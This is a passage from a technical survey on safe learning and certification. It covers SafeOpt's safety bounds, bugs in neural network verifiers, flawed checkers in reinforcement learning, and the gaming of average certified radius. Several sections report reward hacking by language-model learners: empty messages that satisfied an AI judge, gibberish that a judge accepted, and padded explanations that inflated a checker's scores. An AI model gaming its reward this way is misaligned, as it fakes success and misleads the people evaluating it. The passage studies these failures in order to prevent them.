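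Kieto retrained the dynamics model continuously on the policy's latest real games, reducing the error in tower falls to 16%. With the policy's training recipe held fixed, the retrained dynamics model raised the win rate in real games by 9.2 percentage points. But the collapses had occurred despite this retraining. A penalty for moving away from the policy with the best record in real games prevented them. With that penalty in place and the penalty for dying removed, the final policy won 70% of its games from one side of the map and none from the other, where the game's standard opponent also never wins against itself.

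Planning with a learned dynamics model does not always exploit the model's errors. *Dream-MPC* (2026) adjusts actions to raise the reward that such a model predicts, yet predicted and actual rewards stayed close in all three training runs on a task of swinging up a two-link pendulum. This is probably because it looks only a few steps ahead and replans at every step.

A certificate cannot use a short horizon in this way because its guarantee has no time limit. It needs a dynamics model that is calibrated at every state in the region, including states the learner has never visited, but it does not need predictions that stay accurate over many steps. CRABS has no proof that its five networks are calibrated at all these states. One family of algorithms was designed to have a proven range.

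### How SafeOpt enlarges a safe set

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, tunes a controller by trying settings on the real machine. Its certified region is a set of controller settings, and it uses a statistical estimate of each setting's performance instead of a dynamics model. The unknown performance of setting z is f(z), and the lowest safe performance is m. The algorithm starts from at least one setting known to be safe, and it should never try a setting with f(z) < m.

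Each round has four steps:

1. Fit a Gaussian process to the trials so far. For every setting z, this gives an estimate μ(z) and an uncertainty σ(z), which is small near settings already tried and larger elsewhere.
2. Compute a cautious lower bound on performance, μ(z) − β·σ(z).
3. Add a setting z′ to the safe set if the lower bound at some setting z already in the set is at least m + L·|z − z′|, where L is the steepest slope that f can have.
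4. Among the safe settings that might be the best or might help to enlarge the set, try the one with the most uncertain performance.

If the multiplier β is large enough, the real function f lies inside the band μ ± β·σ everywhere, with a probability that the user chooses. The proven formula for β adds a term for measurement noise to B, an upper bound on the RKHS norm of f. This norm is small for gently varying functions and large for wiggly ones, so B limits how wiggly f can be. A smaller B narrows the band, which raises the lower bounds and enlarges the safe set.

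In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) found that every implementation they knew of replaced the proven formula for β with a rule of thumb, usually a constant of 2, 3 or 4. This invalidates the guarantee. Using the formula properly requires a value for B, and they knew of no way to derive one from what engineers normally know about a machine.

They measured the consequences on 100 artificial functions, each with a norm of exactly 10, and ran each version of the algorithm 10,000 times per function. The user's permitted failure rate was 1%. Final performance is scored from 0% at the safety threshold to 100% at the best possible setting.

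| Version of SafeOpt | Runs that never started exploring | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β fixed at 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| B = 20 (cautious) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |

On the worst function, 2,862 of 10,000 runs with β fixed at 2 tried an unsafe setting, as did 1,338 runs with B set too low. The averages over a hundred functions are much lower, and for B = 2.5 the average is below the permitted 1%. But the guarantee is supposed to hold for each function, and a user with a single machine is dealing with only one function.

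Each of these violations is a case of false growth, because SafeOpt only tries settings already in its safe set. As with CRABS, the counts leave out unsafe settings in the set that no run tried. Violations also occurred when Fiedler and colleagues gave the Gaussian process a length scale four times too long, which amounts to assuming that f varies more slowly than it does. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a review of the field, also mentions reports of violations from wrongly chosen Gaussian process settings.

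The researchers chose the wrong values in these experiments beforehand, and SafeOpt does not adjust B to obtain a larger set. But the table shows how choosing values by their results could introduce such errors. With the correct bound, almost a third of runs never start exploring, and with a cautious one, more than two thirds never do. An engineer who tried several values and kept the one that gave the most exploration or the best performance would prefer the two unsafe versions to the two safe ones. Fiedler and colleagues did not test whether engineers do this, but they point out that β cannot be tuned by trial and error in this setting, because the trials would have to be safe already.

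### Estimating the smoothness bound from data

One response is to estimate B from the trials themselves, but the obvious estimate, the norm of the smoothest function that fits the data, is too low. That norm is no larger than the real function's, because the real function may contain wiggles between the data points. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, observed the estimate approaching the true norm from below as they added data, and warned that using it directly would be too optimistic. Although unintentional, this error always favours a larger safe set.

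Their remedy is to generate many random functions that fit the data and use the functions' average norm plus a margin. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) refined this method in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*. They generate 1,000 such functions, sort them by norm and take a value near the top of the list. For the settings in their experiments, they prove that, with 99% confidence, this value is an upper bound with a probability of at least 90%. In a test on 200 artificial functions, the bound was too low for two of them.

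They also tuned the balancing controller of a real rotary pendulum, and all 30 trials were safe. In simulations with added disturbances, standard SafeOpt with a low guess for B frequently violated the safety limit, for instance by crashing a lunar lander. With a high guess, it mostly explored too little or stopped early. The new method stayed safe and improved the reward in all six simulated tasks.

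The proof relies on the strong assumption that the norm of the real function f is a random draw from the same distribution as the norms of the generated functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has access to the process that produces f in nature, so the generated functions only approximate it. Their 200 test functions were random combinations of the same kind of building blocks as the generated functions, so the test provides little evidence about a machine that behaves differently.

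Such differences are most likely at the edge of the safe set. Tokmak and colleagues give the example x(t+1) = k·x(t), where k depends on the controller. With k = 0.9999 the state slowly settles at zero, and with k = 1.0001 it grows without limit. A very small change in the controller's settings can therefore make performance drop sharply, and data from the safe side may show no sign of the drop.

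In *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) instead fit the function on denser and denser grids, observe how quickly the norm of the fit levels off, and extrapolate to its final value. A theorem links the rate of levelling off to the smoothness of the function, which gives the extrapolation a mathematical basis that earlier ones lacked. However, the estimate still comes from fitting a curve to results from finitely many grids. The method also needs noise-free measurements at points that are all safe to try. Those conditions hold when engineers approximate a controller they can already compute, but not when they explore an unknown machine.

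Other recent methods keep the same dependence. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes a known bound on the norm of the error in its initial dynamics model, and explains that no policy can be certified as safe without some structural assumption about unknown dynamics. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) computes its lower bounds differently but builds its safe set from them as SafeOpt does, so a lower bound that is too high would again admit unsafe settings.

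### Assumptions that engineers can check

Since some assumption is unavoidable, Fiedler and colleagues propose choosing one that engineers can judge. Their algorithm, LoSBO, uses only two numbers for safety: the steepest slope L that f can have, and the largest possible measurement error E. After measuring performance y at setting z, it adds every setting z′ with

y − E − L·|z − z′| ≥ m.

The real performance at z is at least y − E, and it can fall by at most L·|z − z′| between z and z′, so f(z′) is at least m. For example, if a trial gives y = 3 with E = 0.5, L = 2 and m = 0, every setting within a distance of 1.25 of z is safe.

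The Gaussian process still decides which safe setting to try next, but it no longer affects which settings count as safe. Its prediction errors, however large, can only slow the search. Engineers can also tune β for faster exploration without enlarging the safe set by mistake, which removes the temptation shown in the table.

On the same 100 functions, LoSBO had no unsafe runs, and only 0.018% of its runs never started. Its final performance was 90.9%, higher than that of any version of SafeOpt. Its developers have not proved that it will always explore well, and they suspect it would not on some unusual functions.

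The zero depends on a correct slope bound. Fiedler and colleagues got theirs by computing the steepest slope of each function on a fine grid and adding 10%, which is impossible when the function is unknown. If the real slope in the example above were 4 instead of 2, the performance at a distance of 1.25 could be as low as −2.5, far below the threshold. An engineer who lowered the slope bound L to get a larger safe set would reintroduce the same kind of false growth.

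Tokmak and colleagues object that the slope is as hard to estimate as the norm, and *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* also calls finding a bound on it "not trivial". Estimating it by trial is circular in the same way as tuning β, because the trials must already be safe. But a slope bound has the advantage of a physical meaning, since it limits how much performance can change when a setting changes by one unit. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving it from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. Engineers can examine a physical argument directly, but a bound from a simulator depends on another dynamics model, which can also be wrong.

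## False growth from errors in the certifier

A perfect dynamics model does not help if the certifier accepts false claims about it. Certifiers do make such errors, but whether a learner would find them without help is harder to establish.

### The ideal network and the deployed one

A proof that a certifier is sound usually concerns an ideal network, which computes with real numbers and never rounds. The deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. In double precision, a common format, adding 1 to 2⁵³ gives 2⁵³ again because the exact result doesn't fit. The order of additions therefore matters:

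(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0, but (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1.

A network's output depends on many long sums, and parallel hardware may add the terms in a different order each time. The same network can then give slightly different scores for the same input and, near a decision boundary, different answers.

A certifier is theoretically sound if its claims hold for the ideal network, and practically sound if they hold for the network as it actually runs. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, conclude that none of the verifiers they tested is practically sound. Verifying in exact arithmetic would not fix this, because the proof would still be about the ideal network.

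Rounding alone usually causes very little false growth. The one-dimensional system from the earlier sections is safe for |x| ≤ 2. If rounding can push each next state outwards by δ, the true safe region ends at 2 − 2δ, while the certifier still accepts states up to 2. In single precision, δ is around 0.0000001. Rounding becomes a problem when something in the network magnifies it.

### Hidden counterexamples

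Programming mistakes can be more serious. They are hard to detect because certifiers are most useful when nobody knows the right answer. If one certifier reports that a network is robust and no other program can confirm or refute the result, it may come from a major advance or from a bug. In a 2023 competition between certifiers, the program Marabou reported that it had verified every case in one set of image-recognition tasks for which no participant could find a counterexample. These results later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver.

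Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, made test cases with known answers. They picked a random point within the permitted distance of an input and trained a network to misclassify it. They also trained the network to answer correctly at every other nearby point that an attack found. Because these aims conflict, they limited how strongly the network preferred the wrong answer, which made that point harder for attacks to find. They also kept training on the points that attacks had found in the last 300 passes through the data, so that fixing one weakness did not reopen another.

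Finally, they ran much stronger attacks and discarded every planted counterexample that these attacks found. That left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks, and a certifier that declares any of these cases robust is wrong.

Zhou and colleagues tested four programs, and three made false claims. NeuralSAT and one configuration of alpha-beta-CROWN, the program used to certify several regions in the earlier sections, each accepted all ten planted cases in two networks with average-pooling layers, which replace each small patch of an image with its average. The 2023 version of Marabou accepted 29 of 30 cases in three other networks. The 2024 version of Marabou and the fourth program, PyRAT, made no false claims, but neither could process the two networks on which the 2023 version had made most of its errors.

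The pooling errors came from a software library that alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT share. The library assumed that neighbouring patches lie exactly side by side, and computed wrong bounds without warning when they did not. Its developers have since fixed the mistake. Because both certifiers had the same bug, their results agreed, and comparing them, as competitions often do to check certifiers, would not have revealed it. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown.

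Pooling layers are mainly used for images, so this bug probably doesn't affect the controllers in the earlier sections. But if engineers tried several network designs and kept the one with the largest certified region, a bug like this could cause false growth even if the learner did nothing to cause it.

### A certifier that accepted a tie

Some certifiers are simple enough for their developers to prove the code itself correct. One kind uses the margin, which is the winning class's lead over another class, and a number L that limits how fast this margin can change as the input changes. It certifies a radius ε if, for every other class,

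margin > L·ε.

In 2021, Leino and colleagues released a program that uses this check to train and certify classifiers. Tobler and colleagues later found several errors in the program while writing a replacement in Dafny, a programming language that can check proofs about code.

One error was in how the original program handled ties. The program added an extra class, "not robust", which should have won whenever a rival class could overtake the winner within the radius. To compute this class's score, the program raised each rival's score by L·ε and took the highest. It should have left out only the winner, but it left out every class whose score equalled the winner's.

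When a network with two classes gives both a score of 0, the input lies exactly on the decision boundary, so the smallest change can alter the answer. In this case, the program left out both classes, which gave "not robust" a score of minus infinity, and certified the input at every radius. Tobler and colleagues found such inputs for three image classifiers.

The program also tended to underestimate L, which it computed from the maximum amount each layer of the network can stretch a vector. It estimated this maximum with the power method, which repeatedly applies the layer to one vector and measures the stretch. The estimate approaches the maximum from below. A value of L that is too low makes the certified radius too large, just as an underestimated smoothness bound enlarges SafeOpt's safe set.

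The replacement uses Gram iteration, which approaches the maximum stretch from above. For example, suppose a layer doubles one coordinate and leaves the other unchanged, so its maximum stretch is 2. Starting from the vector (1, 1), the power method gives successive estimates of 1.58, 1.96 and 1.997, while Gram iteration gives 2.24, 2.03 and 2.001. Stopping early may therefore make the certified region too large with the power method and too small with Gram iteration.

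A separate bug in the original program made L far too small for networks with very small weights in some layers. Tobler and colleagues rescaled two layers of an ordinary digit classifier, leaving its answers practically unchanged. The original program then reported that the classifier was correct and robust on 98.42% of 10,000 test images at a radius of 1.58. They found counterexamples for 8,682 of these certified images.

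The formally verified replacement certifier is sound in exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds its calculations. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether the certifier's conservatism makes up for this rounding. It sometimes did not, but for the three ordinary image classifiers, false certificates appeared only at radii of about 0.000002 or less. At the standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3, a search found no counterexample for any certified test image. The rounding errors were tiny, and most images passed the check by a wide margin.

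Murray then altered the classifiers to magnify their rounding errors. The altered classifiers lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, but the search now found false certificates at the standard radii: 24 for digits, 204 for clothing and 370 for a set of small colour photographs (7.9% of those certified). The certifier could not detect the changes, because in exact arithmetic the altered classifiers were almost the same as the originals. Murray's new certifier also bounds how far rounding can move the scores, and it rejects every certificate that the search had shown to be false.

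### Does training find the errors?

In all these tests, people chose the weights or inputs that exposed the errors. Rewarding a learner for a larger certified region is dangerous if ordinary training can find these errors too.

Tobler and colleagues provide some evidence on this. They trained three classifiers with Leino and colleagues' method, which rewards passing the margin check and uses the faulty estimates of L, then certified each one with both programs.

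| Test images | Certified by the original program | Certified by the formally verified one |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 95.76% | 95.74% |
| Clothing | 83.70% | 83.65% |
| Small photographs | 46.42% | 46.12% |

The original program certified at most 0.3 percentage points more than the sound one on the three classifiers tested. Training against an unsound certifier therefore produced almost no false growth in this small sample, probably because ordinary weights are much larger than those that trigger the worst bug.

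Language models have found such errors during training. In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on tasks in simulated phone apps, with a reward that relied partly on another language model's judgment. On search tasks, the agent learned to send messages that contained no useful information but still satisfied the judge. Nobody had planted this flaw or told the agent to look for it. Adding a check on the messages' style stopped the exploit.

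A checker's accuracy on a fixed test can be a poor predictor of what happens in training. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a language model that was fine-tuned to judge mathematical answers and did well on fixed tests. When it was used to train a learner, its scores diverged from a stronger judge's after about 450 iterations. The learner had begun to produce single characters or long stretches of gibberish, which the fine-tuned judge accepted as correct. A rule-based checker in the same study did not have this problem.

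Whether a run collapses also depends partly on chance. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, five of ten runs against the same judge collapsed, mostly because the learner began to submit empty answers.

Wrong acceptances sometimes raise the reward while barely changing the learner's ability. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied test suites that naturally accept some incorrect computer programs. In Gupta and Joshi's summary, the errors raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on separate tests by only 0.20.

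Most of these studies measure true quality with a second judge or a better test suite, either of which can also be wrong. One recent experiment avoided this problem.

### An experiment with an exact score

Arunkumar and colleagues used the access-control rules from the first section, which allow or block an AI agent's actions, such as sending an email. The decision depends on ten features, including the user's role and whether the message contains personal data. These features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to compute the decision for each one.

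The program can therefore list every minimal sufficient reason for a decision. This is a set of features that settles the decision whatever the other features are, and that no longer does so if any one of them is left out. The learner, a language model with 4 billion parameters, has to explain each decision in a few sentences. Its exact score combines precision P, the share of the cited features that belong to some minimal reason, with recall R, the largest share of any one minimal reason that the explanation covers:

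score = 2·P·R / (P + R).

Excessive length and stating the wrong decision also lower the score. The padded explanation from the first section, which cited eight features when only three mattered, has a recall of 1, a precision of 3/8 and a score of 0.55.

Arunkumar and colleagues built seven checkers, each with a different realistic fault. They trained the learner against each one for 150 steps and recorded the exact score but did not use it in training. At each step, the learner wrote eight explanations of the same decision, and training reinforced those that the checker scored above the group's average.

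A separate audit tests the checkers without the learner, using prepared explanations of known quality, such as faithful, incomplete and padded ones. The selection error is the share of pairs of explanations in which the checker ranks the worse one higher, with ties counting as half. The audit also records whether the checker's scores are too high or too low on average.

The learner's true quality was 0.731 before training. The table shows its true quality after training, on rules it had not trained on. Where the table gives two values, they come from two runs.

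| Checker | Selection error | Average bias | True quality after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0 | none | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Rewards sufficient reasons, ignores padding | 0.209 | too high | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Rewards recall, ignores precision | 0.193 | too high | 0.692 |
| Checks only the stated decision | 0.453 | too high | 0.714 |
| Misreads 5% of features | 0.080 | too low | 0.821 |
| Misreads 15% of features | 0.192 | too low | 0.678, 0.648 |
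| Misreads 30% of features | 0.351 | too low | 0.641 |
| Cannot tell related features apart | 0.036 | too high | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Uses rules with one rule missing | 0.066 | too low | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model identifies the cited features | 0.090 | too low | 0.865 |

Training on the exact score raised true quality to an average of 0.871. The flawed checkers produced four patterns:

- **Gaming.** The two checkers that ignored irrelevant features taught the learner to pad its explanations. Under the first, the reported score ended at 0.940 while true quality fell. The explanations did not become longer, so monitoring their length would not have revealed the padding.
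- **Starvation.** Almost every explanation stated the right decision, so the checker that looked only at the decision gave nearly all of them full marks. With no differences to learn from, 137 of the 150 steps changed nothing.
- **Dilution.** Random misreadings weakened the training signal. At 5% the learner still improved, but at 15% and 30% it ended up worse than it started.
- **Little or no harm.** The last three checkers in the table often gave the wrong score but usually ranked explanations correctly. Ranking is most of what matters when training compares explanations within a group.

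The language model in the last row was a useful test of the audit. Early in training, its scores averaged 0.884 when true quality was 0.731, so Arunkumar and colleagues expected the learner to exploit it. But the audit had found few ranking errors, and the learner finished almost level with the runs that used the exact score.

### What replicated

Arunkumar and colleagues summarized the first set of runs with a formula:

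loss of quality ≈ β × selection error × share of steps that changed the learner.

The loss is relative to training on the exact score. The estimated β is 1.81 for checkers that score too high and 0.77 for those that score too low, which suggests that scoring too high does 2.3 times as much damage as scoring too low. But this difference depends on the last term in the formula. The recall checker and the one that misread 15% of features had almost the same selection error and similar losses (0.179 for the recall checker, 0.193 and 0.223 for the other). The recall checker reached its loss in half as many effective steps.

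The difference was clearer when the experiment was repeated with new software. In matched runs, the drop was 0.122 with the recall checker, 0.083 with the checker that ignored padding, and only 0.018 with 15% misreadings.

Ignoring padding caused a loss in all ten replication runs, and the loss was more than twice its standard error in seven of them. The checker also overstated quality in every run, by 0.14 to 0.31. The four patterns reappeared, although some checkers differed too little to rank.

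The size of the loss from ignoring padding did not replicate. It was 0.218 in the original runs but between 0.017 and 0.096 in the new ones. For the first replication run, the formula predicted a loss of 0.311, but the actual loss was 0.084. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations, including the number of trainable parameters and the numerical precision of the weights, but none accounted for the difference.

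As predicted, a more capable learner was easier to harm. One small language model lost 0.017, which is indistinguishable from zero, but after longer preparatory training it lost 0.087. A certifier that seems safe with a weak learner may therefore need testing again with a stronger one.

They also tried 14 real access policies. In the audit, the checker that ignored padding again scored too high. But the task was so easy that training had little effect, and none of the losses were distinguishable from zero.

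All these runs used small language models to explain access decisions, so applying the result to certified regions is an inference. A language model has to produce a wrongly accepted answer before training can reinforce it, whereas in certified training, gradients pass through the certifier's bound, so a controller could move towards an error without ever producing an example of it. The three image classifiers suggest that this need not happen in practice. This could be tested directly on small systems whose true safe region is already known.

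### Why wrong acceptances invite gaming

Suppose a learner writes eight answers, three of them correct. The checker scores each answer 1 or 0, and training makes each answer more or less likely depending on how far its score is above or below the group's average.

If the checker also accepts one wrong answer, the average is 0.5. The wrong answer and the three correct ones all get the same push of +0.5. If the wrong answer is easier to produce, it will appear more often in later groups and get more pushes.

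If the checker instead rejects one of the three correct answers, the average is 0.25. The two accepted answers get +0.75, and the rejected one gets −0.25. The learner becomes less likely to use one good approach, but every answer it becomes more likely to give is correct.

This explanation applies to errors that the learner can learn to trigger. The learner cannot learn to exploit random errors, and training can still work when there are many of them. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which the reward was reversed for 40% of the questions, yet the learner reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. In one coding experiment, random wrong acceptances did more harm than random wrong rejections, but Arunkumar and colleagues cite a study of school mathematics that found the opposite.

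*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* also tested two checkers that accepted any number close enough to the right answer. One accepted errors in both directions and the other in only one. The one-sided checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start of training but led to worse results, probably because it steadily pushed the learner's answers one way.

Wrong rejections still cause problems. A checker that rejects almost everything leaves the learner with little to learn from, and an incomplete certifier can favour controllers that are easy to analyse over equally safe ones. But these errors tend to lower the reported score, so people can see that something is wrong. With 30% misreadings, the checker's final score was 0.456, below the true quality of 0.641. By contrast, the checkers that ignored padding reported nearly perfect scores while quality fell.

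Arunkumar and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a checker that is too strict over one that is too generous. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends searching for wrong acceptances before training starts, and comparing strict and permissive versions of the checker.

The case for strictness is even stronger for certified regions. If the dynamics model is correct and the certifier never accepts an unsafe state, the certified region C lies inside the true safe region S, and

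size(C) ≤ size(S).

If the certifier accepts only safe states, the certified region can't be larger than the true safe region, however hard the learner tries to enlarge it. This limit no longer holds once the certifier can accept unsafe states.

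## Growth in the measure without growth in safety

Rewarding size can mislead even when every certificate is true, because a single number doesn't show which inputs the certificates cover or how much those inputs matter. The best-studied example is average certified radius, a score for classifiers that use randomized smoothing.

### How randomized smoothing certifies an input

A smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to copies of the input x and returns the answer that an ordinary classifier f gives most often. Let p be the probability of that answer on a noisy copy. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if p is above one half, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer at every input closer to x than

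R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2.

The proof is based on the worst classifier that fits the known p. Moving the input by a distance d moves all its noisy copies by d. The answer's probability falls most if f changes its answer across a flat boundary at right angles to the move. It then drops to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d < R. Since such a classifier is possible, nobody can prove a larger radius from p and σ alone.

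The theorem assumes nothing about f, so it works for networks of any size, but nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues therefore use 100 noisy copies to guess the most common answer, and then N new copies to count how often it occurs. From the count they compute a lower bound on p, which is too high with probability at most α (usually 0.001), and use it in the formula in place of p. If the bound is not above one half, the procedure certifies nothing.

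Some researchers also use the probability of the second most common answer, which can give a larger radius but requires bounding several probabilities at once. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) found in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* that earlier work had divided α among these probabilities incorrectly. The simpler formula avoids this problem.

Even complete agreement among the copies doesn't prove that p is 1. A classifier with p = α^(1/N) would give the same answer N times in a row with probability α, so α^(1/N) is the highest lower bound that N copies can support. The largest possible radius is therefore

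σ·Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N)),

or about 3.8σ for the usual N of 100,000. Many researchers use fewer copies. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) used 10,000 for one set of images and 1,000 for another. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) certified language models with only 200. In one of its tests, the median radii at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1 were 0.456, 0.913 and 1.826, which match the maximum for 200 copies at each noise level. Drawing more copies would probably have raised these medians without any change to the classifier.

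### A constant classifier with a high score

Average certified radius is the mean of R over a set of test inputs, counting R as zero for every input the smoothed classifier gets wrong. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues prove that a classifier that always gives the same answer can reach an arbitrarily high average if N is large enough.

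The proof is short. Suppose there are K classes and the classifier always names the most common one. It is right on at least 1/K of the inputs. Noise never changes its answer, so each of those inputs gets the largest possible radius, and

average certified radius ≥ (1/K)·σ·Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N)).

As N grows, α^(1/N) approaches 1 and the right side grows without limit.

Sun and colleagues compare this classifier with a much better one in an example with two equally common classes, where σ = 1 and α = 0.001. The better classifier gives the right answer on 90% of the noisy copies of each input, so its smoothed version is right on every input. The table shows their average certified radii.

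| Noisy copies per input (N) | Always the same answer | Right on 90% of copies |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The first entry follows from the formula. With N = 50, the lower bound on p is 0.001^(1/50), or 0.871, which gives a radius of Φ⁻¹(0.871) = 1.13. Half the inputs get this radius and the other half get zero, so the average is 0.565. For the better classifier, 45 of 50 copies typically give the right answer, so the lower bound is only about 0.707, which gives a radius of 0.544 for every input.

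The ranking changes twice as N increases, although neither classifier changes. Beyond 200 copies, the constant classifier stays ahead. At N = 100,000 its average is about 1.9, while the better classifier's average can never exceed Φ⁻¹(0.9), or 1.28. All the certificates behind these numbers are valid, apart from the permitted error α.

The constant classifier is less competitive when there are more classes. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten equally common classes, it would score about 0.38 at σ = 1 and N = 100,000, compared with 0.534 for a network simply trained on noisy images. Setting σ to 2.5 would raise the constant classifier's score to 0.95, but researchers normally compare classifiers at the same σ. The more practical problem is how the score weights improvements in ordinary classifiers.

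### Why easy inputs pay the most

Φ⁻¹(p) becomes very steep as p approaches 1. At σ = 1, its slope is about 2.5 at p = 0.5, 37 at p = 0.99 and 297 at p = 0.999. With N = 100,000, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the certified radius from 2.3 to 3.0. Raising p from 0 to 0.76 on another input, which starts with no certificate, also adds about 0.7.

The two improvements therefore add the same amount to the average. The first corrects f on 9 of every 1,000 noisy copies of an input that the smoothed classifier already gets right. The second corrects f on 760 of every 1,000 noisy copies of an input that the smoothed classifier got wrong, and makes the smoothed classifier's answer right.

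Improving a hard input from p = 0.1 to p = 0.4 adds nothing to the score, since the smoothed classifier still has no certificate there. A learner that follows small improvements in the score therefore gets no signal to start improving such inputs. Raising p on an easy input raises the score a lot, though it may not be easy to do.

### Records from easy inputs

Sun and colleagues surveyed 13 papers on randomized smoothing from major conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten of them adapted the network or its training and claimed a new record. Seven of those ten based the claim on average certified radius alone, without showing better accuracy at every radius.

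They then compared the training methods on CIFAR-10. The table shows the results at σ = 1. Each percentage is the share of test images that the classifier gets right with a certificate of at least the stated radius, so the column for radius 0 is ordinary accuracy (without abstentions). CAT-RS, published in 2023, had the highest average among the earlier methods.

| Training method | Average certified radius | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 |
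|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images only | 0.534 | 51.5% | 36.5% | 23.8% | 6.0% |
| MACER | 0.760 | 39.5% | 34.6% | 28.9% | 18.6% |
| CAT-RS | 0.815 | 43.2% | 37.2% | 31.0% | 19.3% |
| Sun and colleagues' method | 0.844 | 42.0% | 36.5% | 31.1% | 20.6% |

MACER raised the average certified radius by 42% over simple noise training but lost 12 percentage points of accuracy. Its loss has one term for wrong answers and another for small certified radii. *MACER* explains that the second term applies only to inputs the classifier already gets right. The loss therefore never rewards larger radii on the hardest inputs, though it still penalizes wrong answers on them.

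The gains at large radii are real. A user who needs protection up to radius 2 should prefer any of the three newer methods to simple noise training, but one who mainly needs correct answers or protection against very small changes should not. The average favours the first user's needs, though this isn't visible from the average alone.

Other methods have the same tendency. Sun and colleagues used gradient size to measure how strongly easy inputs (p above 0.5) and hard inputs (p below 0.5) influenced the network's parameters. In simple noise training, an easy input had less than half the influence of a hard one, but in CAT-RS it had more than four times as much.

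To see how far this could go, they designed a training method that deliberately favours easy inputs. It makes three changes to simple noise training:

1. Partway through training, discard the images that the network still finds hard. At σ = 1, this means those with p below 0.4.
2. Show the remaining images more often if their estimated certified radius is large.
3. For images that the network gets right, search for noise of the same strength that makes it fail, and train on that noise.

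At σ = 1, the method discarded 42% of the training images and still set the record of 0.844. All three changes contributed. Discarding alone gave 0.665, the other two together gave 0.818, and only the full combination clearly beat CAT-RS. At σ = 0.25, the advantage over CAT-RS was too small to distinguish from variation between runs. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, the method achieved 85% to 97% of the improvement that earlier methods made over simple noise training.

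Discarding hard images does not always reduce accuracy. At σ = 0.25, discarding alone barely changed ordinary accuracy (81.2% instead of 81.3%) and improved accuracy at radii 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Some hard images may have hindered training while adding little to what the network learned. This could not have been determined from the average, which rises even when the network stops learning to classify those images.

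Researchers trained most of the methods with losses other than average certified radius, then compared the results by that average. So selection on this score can happen when people decide which designs to keep and publish, even if no optimizer uses it. This resembles choosing the dynamics model that gives the largest certified region. The survey and the gradients don't prove that the score caused the shift towards easy inputs, because researchers who wanted large radii for other reasons might have made the same choices. But the experiment shows that a method can set a record by neglecting hard inputs.

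### Classes that lose their accuracy

Neglected inputs can belong mostly to a few classes. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with different amounts of noise and measured accuracy separately for each class.

| Noise σ | Average radius, wrong answers as zero | Average radius, right answers only | Accuracy on worst class | Accuracy on best class |
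|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 67.8% | 93.4% |
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 42.4% | 81.9% |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.07 | 20.8% | 72.8% |
| 3.00 | 0.32 | 1.80 | 1.2% | 41.0% |

From σ = 0.12 to σ = 0.5, the usual average nearly doubled while worst-class accuracy fell by 25 points. From 0.5 to 1, the average hardly changed, but worst-class accuracy halved. At σ = 1, one classifier recognized 68% of ships but only 22% of cats.

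Averaging over only the right answers makes the score even more misleading. That average kept rising until σ = 3, where the classifier recognized almost no images from its worst class. As the noise increased, only the easiest images remained in the average.

Mohapatra and colleagues trace part of the problem to smoothing itself. Suppose the inputs of one class occupy a small region surrounded by another class. With a large σ, most noisy copies of an input in the small region land outside it, so the surrounding class wins the vote and the small region shrinks or can even disappear. They prove that this happens to bounded regions when the noise is strong enough, and training on noisy images does not necessarily prevent it.

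### A stable answer can be wrong

A classifier can give a wrong answer with a large certified radius. Average certified radius accounts for this on a test set, where the correct answers are known, by counting the radius of each wrong answer as zero. Once the classifier is in use, the correct answers are unknown, so this correction is not possible.

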